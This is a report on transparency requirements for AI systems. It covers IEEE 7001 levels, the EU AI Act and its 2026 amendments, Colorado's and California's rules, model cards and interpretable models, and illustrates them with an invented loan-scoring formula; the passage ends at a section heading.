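# Transparency requirements for AI systems: documentation, runtime explanations and audit logs

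## What kinds of transparency are there, and who needs each?

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means giving a particular reader true and usable information about how a system works or why it acted. The reader might be a person whose loan application a computer turned down, an engineer who certifies robots as safe, or a judge. The information comes in three forms: documents that people write before a system goes into use, explanations that accompany or follow a particular output, and records that the system writes as it runs. Laws and technical standards call for all three. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021), a paper on a draft standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), cites a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, more often than any other principle.

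The guidelines share the word "transparency" but often differ on its meaning. A set of British principles for robotics called a robot transparent if its users could tell that it was a machine. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, treats transparency as the means by which people understand and challenge a system's results. An expert group advising the European Commission defined it as a combination of traceability, explainability and communication. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) separates "assurance transparency", the visibility of the human decisions behind a system, from "machine transparency", the visibility of what goes on inside it. It adds that people often say "transparency" when they mean only machine transparency.

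The meaning of "explainability" also varies. Winfield and colleagues define it as the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making process, which makes it the part of transparency meant for lay people. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) also treats explainability as part of transparency. But it cites other researchers who do the reverse, and practitioners who use "interpretability" for an expert's understanding of the whole system and "explainability" for explaining a single decision to a user. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) finds several meanings in European and French legal texts alone.

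These disagreements seem to matter once somebody has to comply with a rule, though Beaudouin and colleagues regard them as unimportant in themselves. By some definitions, an organisation that publishes its raw source code has been transparent, even if nobody can follow the code. The IEEE draft is stricter and requires the information to be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and presented in a form that is meaningful to its reader. The same source code may therefore meet the IEEE test for a forensic engineer but not for a loan applicant.

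### One refused loan

An invented lender makes the differences easier to see. A software firm sells the lender a rule for scoring people who apply for loans:

score = 600 + income in thousands of euros − 40 × missed payments − credit utilisation in per cent

Credit utilisation is the share of a person's available credit that they have used. A score of 550 or more passes. One applicant has an income of 30,000 euros, one missed payment and 60% utilisation. She scores 600 + 30 − 40 − 60 = 530, so the lender refuses her.

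The software firm is the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. The lender is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The applicant is the *affected person*, someone an organisation makes a decision about with the system's help. The formula in this example barely counts as AI, but it is short enough for a reader to check every claim about it by hand.

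*Static documentation* is information about a system that is fixed before use and is the same for every case. The provider's manual might give the formula, the pass mark, the past loans from which the firm chose its weights, and the kinds of loan for which the rule is unsuitable. A *runtime explanation* is an account of one output or action, which the system or its operator produces during operation or on request afterwards. An example is a letter telling the applicant how she came to score 530. A *log* consists of time-stamped records that the system writes as it runs. One record might show that at 10:42 on 3 March, version 2.1 of the rule received the values 30, 1 and 60 and returned 530. Someone may first read that record two years later, to answer a question that nobody had thought of when the provider designed the log.

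Documentation, explanations and logs can each fail even when the other two are sound. The manual may accurately describe the current version while the lender still runs last year's. The letter explaining a decision may be clear but false. The log may be complete but too long for anyone to find the relevant entry. One kind of transparency can also support another. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a flight recorder for robots whose log could also help a robot answer its user's questions.

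### Before and after a decision

Lawyers sorted explanations in a similar way when they debated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. After the EU adopted it in 2016, many commentators said that it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the commentators had confused different kinds of explanation, and asked two questions about any proposed explanation.

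Explanations differ in what they cover and when they are given. They may cover the system's functionality, meaning its general logic, its criteria and the consequences to expect from it, or a specific decision, including the data and weights that counted in that case. Computer scientists call these "global" and "local" explanations. Explanations can be given *ex ante*, before the decision, or *ex post*, after it. In credit scoring, for example, the provider can tell people before scoring them what types of data the system considers and how a score may affect their interest rate. Afterwards, it can repeat this and also tell a person her score, which of her data went into it and how much each item weighed.

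An explanation can cover the system as a whole or a specific decision, and it can be given before or after the decision. Wachter and colleagues hold that one of these four combinations is impossible, because nobody can give the reasons for a specific decision before it is made. On this view, a legal duty to inform people when an organisation collects their data could only require a description of the system. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that the right to explanation was not illusory.

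Wachter and colleagues concede an exception to the empty combination. If a model is simple or linear and its owner discloses it in full, people can in principle predict the reasons for a decision in advance. The lender's rule is such a model, so an applicant with the manual can calculate the 530 before she fills in the form. Publishing the many millions of learned weights in a neural network would not let her do this, so how much static documentation can help an affected person depends heavily on the kind of model. Even with the lender's rule, she can only forecast the result. To learn whether the lender really put 30, 1 and 60 into that version of the formula, she or someone acting for her needs the log.

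The log fits none of the four combinations because it does not yet explain anything. Beaudouin and colleagues place it under traceability, the ability to find the factors that contributed to a result. They treat traceability as a condition for an audit, since an auditor has to find those factors before evaluating them.

### Five groups of readers

Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a supervised self-driving car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist and that she must take over. The engineers who examine the failure later would find that warning useless. They need to see every stage of the car's processing, which would have overwhelmed the driver. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) recommends more generally that designers identify their readers before choosing a technique, and warns that people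 within one group of readers may also want different things.

The IEEE standard turns this thought into a scheme for measurement. IEEE (2022) published the final version, IEEE 7001, in March 2022. It applies to robots and vehicles and also to pure software, such as chatbots and systems that suggest medical diagnoses. Winfield chaired the working group, and the 2021 paper sets out its reasoning. There are five groups of readers:

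- Users need to know what the system is doing and why, so that they trust it as much as it deserves and no more.
- The general public and bystanders need to know that they are dealing with a machine, and what data it collects about them.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the designers tested the system. At higher levels this extends to source code and the origin of the training data.
- Accident investigators need to reconstruct what happened and, ideally, how the system was deciding at the time.
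- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret what the investigators find. They may also need evidence about the company, such as its quality management and its assessment of ethical risks.

In one of the standard's worked scenarios, on credit scoring, loan applicants are the non-expert end users. The provider and the deployer both count as "designers", the people who must supply the transparency.

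For each group, the standard has a scale from 0, no transparency, to 5, the most that the drafters thought achievable. Each level above 0 is a requirement that the assessor judges as either met or not met. Winfield and colleagues printed two of the scales, shortened and reworded for robots, and left level 5 for users undefined, although the standard defines it. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), a study of what designers think of IEEE 7001, gives the user levels in their general wording from an August 2021 draft. It reports no significant change relevant to the study between that draft and the published text.

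| Level | Users of robots, from Winfield and colleagues | Users of any system, from Schor and colleagues | Investigators of robot accidents, from Winfield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or none | None |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Accessible information, with scenarios and general principles | A device that records the surroundings, for playback |
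| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | The log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of activity in a given situation | The reasons for those decisions as well |
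| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools for viewing the log |

The scale for users moves from static documentation at level 2 to runtime explanation at level 3. A care robot's "what would you do if...?" function would let an elderly owner ask what the robot would do if she fell, so she could get a sense of how it behaves before she has to rely on it. The levels are not cumulative, so a designer may offer the interactive version of the manual instead of the plain one.

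For investigators, each level adds to the ones before it, and every level after the playback device concerns the log. Suppose the care robot knocks its owner over. Playback shows her standing in its path. At level 2, the log shows that a sensor registered an obstacle and that the wheels kept turning. At level 3, it also shows that the robot had decided to carry on, and at level 4, that it did so because it had classed the obstacle as a curtain. Level 5 adds a way to view the log but no new information.

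IEEE 7001's drafters set every level above 1 beyond common practice in 2021, and thought the two question-answering functions were beyond the state of the art in robotics. Some of these aims are still unmet. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviews systems that reconfigure themselves as they run, using a separate scale from 0 to 5. None of the implemented approaches it covers got past level 2, at which a system notices that its behaviour calls for an explanation and supplies one. IEEE 7001's top user level requires explanations fitted to the reader, which begin only at level 3 on the review's scale.

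### What a level is worth

A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a buyer learns almost nothing from being told only that a product is compliant. Winfield and colleagues call such a claim misleading and want a separate result for each group. Their invented hospital cleaning robot needs levels 1 and 2 for users and for the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. It doesn't need a "why did you just do that?" function, because it does only a few things and signals them with lights and sounds. The requirement to justify any omitted levels is perhaps the most useful part of the scheme.

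The yes-or-no test is limited, though, because an assessor can easily confirm that a robot has a "why" function but will find it much harder to establish whether its answers are honest, as the standard's definition of transparency requires.

The levels also don't rank usefulness, and they don't rank difficulty very well. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems. Level 2 was rated difficult to provide by 16 of 32 respondents, compared with 11 of 31 for level 3 and 12 of 31 for level 4. The researchers then interviewed 22 of the group, showing each person one level and one of the standard's scenarios. Four thought the level was appropriate, eleven thought it was appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven thought it was not appropriate at all.

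The credit-scoring scenario, for which the standard recommends levels 1 to 3, did worst. All the interviewees who saw it found the level they were shown incomplete, unrealistic or unsuited to the setting. A product manager in finance said it lacked advice on what a refused applicant could do next, and that without this the information was "just a justification from the provider". A software engineer pointed out that a malicious colleague with three or four true reasons for a refusal could meet the requirement by choosing the most offensive one. The interviewees were builders, more than half of them working in France, and no loan applicants took part. The interviews are therefore decent evidence of what builders would willingly implement, but weak evidence of what applicants want.

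The drafters also left open whether it is enough to hand over the information as it stands or whether someone must put it in context first, a question that matters for every log. Winfield and colleagues report that the working group argued over this both across and within the groups of readers. Many readers cannot interpret a bare log. But if the system interprets its own log, that interpretation is another output of the system under examination and may add errors or bias. The two scales suggest a partial answer, which is to give users explanations and give investigators raw records with tools for viewing them. Level 4 for investigators complicates this answer, because a "reason" in the log is already the system's own interpretation.

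An auditor who has the lender's formula and the log line with 30, 1, 60 and 530 can redo the sum, so she doesn't need the system to give a reason. With a neural network, she could have every input, weight and intermediate value on file and still be unable to tell why it refused the loan. The working group asked whether such a system counts as transparent if all its parts are open to inspection, and did not settle on an answer.

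## What do laws and standards ask for?

IEEE 7001 could leave that question open because compliance is voluntary. Legislators have mostly avoided it by listing the specific information owed, who owes it, to whom and by when. Under most of these laws, the provider must tell the deployer what the system is for and where it fails, the deployer must tell the affected person that it used the system, and a regulator can inspect the documentation. The laws differ most in how much the affected person learns.

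### The chain of duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official outline of the law, lists nine banned practices and a set of high-risk uses, which include sorting CVs, scoring exams, rating people's credit, and AI safety components in products, for example in robot-assisted surgery. Most of the Act's transparency duties apply only to high-risk systems.

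The lender's formula might not count as AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the legal definition, which says that an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". If someone at the software firm picked the weights by hand, the formula probably doesn't meet this definition. If a machine-learning program set them from past loans, the Act is more likely to apply, although the arithmetic is identical. This report assumes from here on that a program set the weights.

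Most of the information that the software firm must produce as provider is for the regulator. Before selling the rule, it must write technical documentation (Article 11) and register the system in an EU database, and afterwards report serious incidents. It must give the lender instructions for use (Article 13) and a system that logs events automatically (Article 12). The lender must tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system in deciding on her loan. Article 86 lets her ask for an explanation of the system's part in the refusal, in addition to any rights she has under the GDPR. The Act gives her no right to see the technical documentation or the log.

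Article 50 stands apart from this chain because it applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It contains four duties:

- The provider of a chatbot must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- The provider of a system that generates text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can detect its origin.
- A deployer that uses AI to read people's emotions, or to sort them by biological traits, must inform them.
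- A deployer that publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The same goes for AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

These notices disclose that AI is involved, but they don't explain how it works or why it produced a particular result. The lender's scoring rule doesn't require any of these notices, but a chatbot on the lender's website would.

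### The new timetable

Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment changed this with less than a week to spare. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The dates are now these:

- **2 August 2026:** Article 50 applies, as originally planned.
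- **2 December 2026:** This was the deadline for marking the output of generative systems that were on the market before August. Newer systems had no such transition.
- **2 December 2027:** Duties begin for high-risk systems in the listed uses, including credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028:** Duties begin for high-risk systems that are part of regulated products.
- **2 August 2030:** High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if they were on the market before the duties began.

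Systems in private use that were on the market before the starting date are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly after it. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. If the software firm first sells version 2.1 of its rule in November 2027, it can keep selling that version for years without the new documents or logs. A competitor that launches an identical product in January 2028 must have all of them.

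The Omnibus also eases the documentation duties somewhat by letting "small mid-caps" give the contents of the technical documentation in a simplified form, as small companies already could. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes small mid-caps as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to 150 million euros or a balance sheet of up to 129 million euros. The Commission must draw up the simplified form, and the outside bodies that assess some products must accept it.

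A second change affects the public database. A provider may decide that its system isn't high-risk even though it serves a listed use, for instance because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The provider must still register the system, but no longer has to publish a short summary of its reasons. It must also still document its assessment, which regulators can request. Journalists, researchers and other outsiders lose a summary they could have used to spot doubtful claims.

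The amendments also change how documents are shared. If a company buys a general-purpose AI system and turns it into a credit scorer, that company becomes the provider, and the original provider must help it comply. The amended text specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, and it adds fines for refusing. The original provider can still avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An equality body that wants documents under the Act must now request them through the national regulator, but it keeps any power it has under other laws to ask the company directly.

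Machinery leaves the Act's direct high-risk requirements altogether. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028.

### Colorado's statute, step by step

Colorado adopted a similar chain after abandoning a more ambitious law. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination by requiring developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The act also required deployers to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* reports that businesses objected to the act's broad risk-management duties and impact assessments.

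Colorado's original AI law never took effect. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, and Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The attorney general had no plans to enforce the law, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026).

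The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that computes an output from personal data and "materially influences" a decision about lending, jobs, housing or another listed subject. The output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the result. The technology doesn't have to infer anything, so the act covers the lender's formula however the firm chose its weights. An exception for spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning might apply to a loan officer who does the calculation in a spreadsheet and then considers the result.

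Suppose the lender turns down the same applicant at a branch in Denver in February 2027. By then the software firm must have given the lender a statement of the rule's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and the categories of data behind it, along with instructions for use, monitoring and human review. The firm must also announce updates that are likely to change the scores materially. It may protect its trade secrets, but if it withholds information that the lender needs for its own disclosures, it must say so.

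Before using the score, the lender must give the applicant clear notice that it uses such a system. A prominent link near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of the refusal, the lender must send her a plain-language description of the decision and the rule's role in it, an explanation of her rights, and simple instructions for finding out more. She can use these instructions to learn the rule's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has told the lender.

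She can also correct wrong data and ask a person to reconsider, although the lender must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correct covers facts but not scores, so she cannot demand that the lender change the 530 itself. If the missed payment on her record is a bank's mistake, however, she can get the 1 changed to a 0. The formula then gives 600 + 30 − 0 − 60 = 570, which is a pass.

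Nothing on this list is clearly a reason for the decision. The Colorado act requires the lender to describe the rule's role, but does not expressly require it to tell the applicant that the missed payment lowered her score by 40 points. The human reviewer, by contrast, must have access to the principal factors behind the score. Lenders are a partial exception because federal credit law already requires them to give reasons for a refusal. A federal notice also satisfies the Colorado act if it contains everything the act requires.

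The lender must keep records for at least three years after the decision, and the software firm must keep its own for at least three years after creating them. The records must be enough to show compliance, and the lender's may include version numbers and change histories. The act does not expressly require a log line with the values 30, 1, 60 and 530, so a company could keep the required records and still be unable to reconstruct a particular score.

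Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the applicant gains no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks it can be corrected, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 to implement the act in its first budget year, assuming the work would take four-tenths of one employee's time.

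Much depends on the rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, his office filed a draft on 11 August, issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The August draft set out what the notice after a refusal must contain, when a system "materially influences" a decision, and what counts as meaningful human review, according to Byte Back. The final rules could therefore still fill the gap on reasons.

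In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit against the 2024 act might also delay its replacement. The litigation was continuing on 8 October, according to the trade-news report *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

### California, South Korea and the frontier laws

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's act but differ in scope (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, which are those that have revenue of roughly $28 million or more, process the data of at least 100,000 people or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data. They also apply only where the technology replaces human decision-making. If a loan officer understands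 the 530, considers it with the rest of the file and has the power to overrule it, the lender has no obligations under California's rules, but Colorado's act would still require everything described above.

Where the California rules do apply, they give the applicant more. Before using the system, the business must give her a notice explaining which categories of her data affect the output, the kind of output, and the human's role. Afterwards she can ask for the system's purpose, the parameters that produced her output, the output itself and how the business used it. With the lender's formula, an honest answer would let her recalculate the result herself. The business must also let her opt out in advance or appeal to a human afterwards, with some exceptions. A company can avoid all these requirements by adding a competent human reviewer, which may be good for applicants if the review is real.

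South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines requirements that the EU spreads over several articles. Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative or "high-impact" AI, and must label generated content. High-impact AI includes loan screening. The operator of a high-impact system must be able to explain the result and the main criteria behind it, as far as technically possible, and must keep documents on its safety measures. The "technically possible" limit matters a great deal for neural networks but makes no difference to the lender, whose formula is easy to explain.

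California's and New York's laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, open those developers' safety practices to inspection, but neither would help a refused applicant, even if one of these models had scored her. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

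The table sorts the duties into the three kinds of transparency. A general notice counts as static documentation because it is the same for everyone. Content labels and incident reports fit less neatly. They are grouped with runtime explanations because they concern a particular output or event, although a label indicates only where the content came from. A dash means that the duties described above include none of that kind.

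| Law | Static documentation | Runtime explanation | Logs and other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation, instructions for use, database entry, notice to affected people | Explanation of the system's role on request; reports of serious incidents | Automatic logs of events |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Notice of chatbots, emotion recognition and biometric sorting | Marks and labels on AI-made content | – |
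| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developer's documentation and update notices; notice before use | Description of an adverse decision within 30 days; more detail on request | Records of compliance, kept for three years |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Notice before use, including how the system works | Parameters, output and use of the output, on request | – |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Advance notice to users | Result and main criteria where technically possible; labels on generated content | Documents on safety measures |
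| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks | Reports of critical safety incidents | – |

Of these duties, only the EU's for high-risk systems require the system itself to write a log. An employee could compile the records required in Colorado and South Korea by hand.

### What a harmonised standard does

The AI Act's requirements are general, so a provider may know that its documentation must be clear and its logs adequate without knowing what would satisfy an inspector. Harmonised standards provide the detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission has published the reference of a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers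 unless they can show otherwise. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but must then prove compliance by other means.

For some manufacturers, the presumption also affects who checks the product. Product-safety law sometimes lets a company assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a toy maker may do this for a toy with a high-risk AI component only if it has also applied standards that cover all the Act's high-risk requirements. "Common specifications", which the Commission can write as a substitute for standards, also qualify. If neither exists, the toy maker needs an outside assessor. The software firm in the lending example never needs one because providers of credit-scoring systems assess themselves, so its system can start scoring applicants before anyone independent has read the technical documentation.

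The European standards for the AI Act are late. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was prEN 18286 on quality management. Another draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council still cited the delay as a reason to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. They also told the Commission to request joint standards that would let a manufacturer meet the AI Act and its own sector's rules together.

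Following a finished standard from another body doesn't give a provider a presumption of conformity. In December 2026 a provider can follow IEEE 7001 or ISO/IEC 42001 (a 2023 international standard on how organisations manage their AI work), and either may improve its documents. The codes of practice that the Commission encourages for marking AI-made content also carry no presumption, according to the preamble to the Omnibus. The Commission can still judge such a code adequate, which should reassure a company that follows it.

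### The dispute over burden and delay

The official argument for postponing the European duties is that companies could not reasonably prepare for them. Standards were missing, many countries had not set up the authorities that would supervise the rules, and the European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs without justification. The Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), says the changes are meant to prevent legal uncertainty. Members approved them by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

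American businesses make a similar case about Colorado. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups objected in October to the short time for compliance and to possible conflicts with existing laws. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules, or failing that, a grace period or staged dates. He argued that parts of the October draft went beyond the statute and complained that the state had published no estimate of the costs. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that this promise was not binding and did not define those words.

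At the same hearing, however, the privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging stronger rules. Delay harms the people the rules protect. In Europe, someone refused a loan in 2027 may not receive a notice that the original timetable would have given her. Someone refused in 2029 may not receive one either, because of the exemption for older systems.

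Crenshaw has a point about rules that appear only weeks before companies must follow them. But the Colorado statute already gives most companies 60 days to correct a mistake, and a department with less than half an extra employee is unlikely to pursue many small ones. The European argument is strongest for technical documentation and logs, where a company that guesses wrong may have to rebuild its system once the standard is published. It is much weaker for the notice to affected people, because a lender needs no technical standard to tell an applicant that a high-risk system scored her. The Omnibus still postponed that duty along with the rest.

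## What can documents written before use tell a reader?

A refused applicant may receive a notice only a sentence long. The documents about the AI system are much longer, but they are finished before it scores her. They can describe what the system is for, how its developer built it and how often it went wrong in tests.

### From datasheets to instructions for use

A *datasheet* describes a collection of data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where components normally come with a sheet listing their characteristics. It proposed that anyone who releases a dataset should answer a standard list of questions: why it exists, what it contains, how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, and who maintains it. If the software firm's past loans all date from years of low unemployment, an engineer should be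 able to learn this from the datasheet.

A *model card* describes a trained model in a page or two. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers give the model's intended use, its training and test data, its limitations and, above all, separate error rates for different groups of people. One sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, shows that the program wrongly detected smiles much more often in older men than in other people, a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

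A *system card* covers a model and the parts around it, such as filters, tools and rules of use. These parts matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent can delete a file only if someone has given it access to files, so a card for the underlying language model leaves out much of the danger. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, which reports tests for invented facts, unfair treatment, hacking ability and resistance to users who try to get round the agent's rules.

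Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and Annex IV lists what it must contain. This includes the system's general logic and main design choices, the origin and preparation of the training data, signed and dated test reports, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable harms, arrangements for human oversight, and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and hold it for ten years.

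The instructions for use under Article 13 contain some of the same information in less detail. They also include what a deployer needs in daily work: what input data the system expects, how to interpret its output, how to maintain it, and how to collect and read its logs.

| Document | Main reader | What that reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Engineer choosing training data | Whether the data covers the people and conditions that the model will meet |
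| Model card | Buyer or engineer choosing a model | Whether the intended use fits, and which groups suffer more errors |
| System card | Customer, researcher or journalist | Which dangers the developer tested for, and which it left out |
| Technical documentation | Regulator or outside assessor | Whether the test reports support the provider's claims |
| Instructions for use | Deployer | Whether its own purpose, data and staff meet the provider's conditions |

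The middle column does not include the affected person. She may find a public model card, but it was written for other readers.

### A model card for the lender's rule

Suppose the software firm publishes this card for its scoring rule. Like many developers, it leaves out the formula.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | Loan score, version 2.1 |
| Purpose | Scoring applications for personal loans of up to 10,000 euros; unsuitable for mortgages, hiring or choosing tenants |
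| Inputs | Income, missed payments, credit utilisation |
| Data | 50,000 loans granted from 2019 to 2023 for training; 10,000 others for testing |
| People who repaid but scored below the pass mark | 11% overall; 18% of those under 30; 9% of those aged 30 and over |
| People who defaulted but scored at or above it | 34% overall; 30% of those under 30; 35% of those aged 30 and over |
| Known limits | No data on people whom lenders refused; few self-employed borrowers |

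A lender with many student customers can learn from this documentation that the rule turns away reliable young borrowers at twice the rate of reliable older ones. A regulator can ask why. Both should also worry about the first known limit, which is that the firm could observe repayment only by people who got a loan, so nobody knows how the rule performs on the kind of people lenders used to reject.

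The refused applicant, who is 27, learns from the card which three facts about her went into the score, and that 18% of the young borrowers who repaid would have been refused. She doesn't learn whether her refusal is one of those mistakes, or which of the three facts led to it. A second applicant, with an income of 20,000 euros, no missed payments and 90% utilisation, scores 600 + 20 − 0 − 90 = 530, the same as she did. She was refused because of a missed payment, whereas he has never missed one. The card is the same for both of them, so it can't contain the reason for either refusal.

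### When the document is the whole explanation

If the firm adds the formula and the pass mark to the card, the card explains every decision the rule will ever produce. Readers can also make comparisons that they couldn't make from any individual letter. Someone who earns 100,000 euros, has missed three payments and uses 20% of his credit scores 600 + 100 − 120 − 20 = 560 and gets his loan, while the applicant with one missed payment does not. Under this rule, 40,000 euros of extra income cancels out a missed payment, and anyone can now argue about whether it should. But the formula doesn't justify deducting 40 points for each missed payment. To judge that number, a critic would need to know about the past loans and how the training program used them.

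In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) defines a "black box" as a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Developers often deploy one and then use a second, simpler method to explain its results. Rudin argues that some of these explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. An *interpretable* model, simple enough for people to follow directly, avoids this problem because the model is its own explanation.

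Rudin argues that interpretable models need not predict less accurately than other models, at least for data in which each column has a clear meaning, such as income. She calls the opposite belief, which many developers hold, a myth. Her best-known example is a rule with three conditions that was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A computer program found the rule using records from Broward County, Florida. The rule predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. When many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

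In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest that asked entrants to build a black-box model from data on home-equity loans and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead. Rudin and Radin (2019) report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* that it was about as accurate as the black boxes.

Rudin suggests that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task. This alternative deserves more attention than it gets because it bans nothing and would let people compare accuracy for each product instead of arguing about it in general.

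Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, the kind of data most lenders have. It is weaker for photographs, speech and free text, where the inputs are pixels or fragments of sound and words, and no short formula performs nearly as well as a neural network. Rudin has helped design image classifiers that are easier to follow because they compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but nobody has a comparable substitute for a large language model.

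Companies also object that competitors would copy a published rule and applicants would game it. Rudin answers that people can game a system mainly when its designers have built it badly. That seems right for missed payments, since an applicant who raises her score by paying on time has done what the lender wants. Her answer is less convincing for utilisation. An applicant could lower hers from 60% to 40% by opening another credit card she doesn't need. She would then score exactly 550 and pass, despite being no better at repaying debts.

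A third reply is that people don't always use a clear model well. Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that a linear formula with a huge number of inputs may be no easier to grasp than a neural network. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people, including tasks where participants used a model to help estimate New York apartment prices. The models made identical predictions, but only some participants could see how they worked. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow its good advice more closely. People who saw a clear model were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

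That result is a good reason not to rely on a busy loan officer to catch errors just because she can see the formula. It isn't an argument against publishing the formula for applicants or auditors, who have time to check a single decision afterwards. If a lender's formula has three inputs, the best remaining argument for keeping it secret is commercial.

### How well developers fill them in

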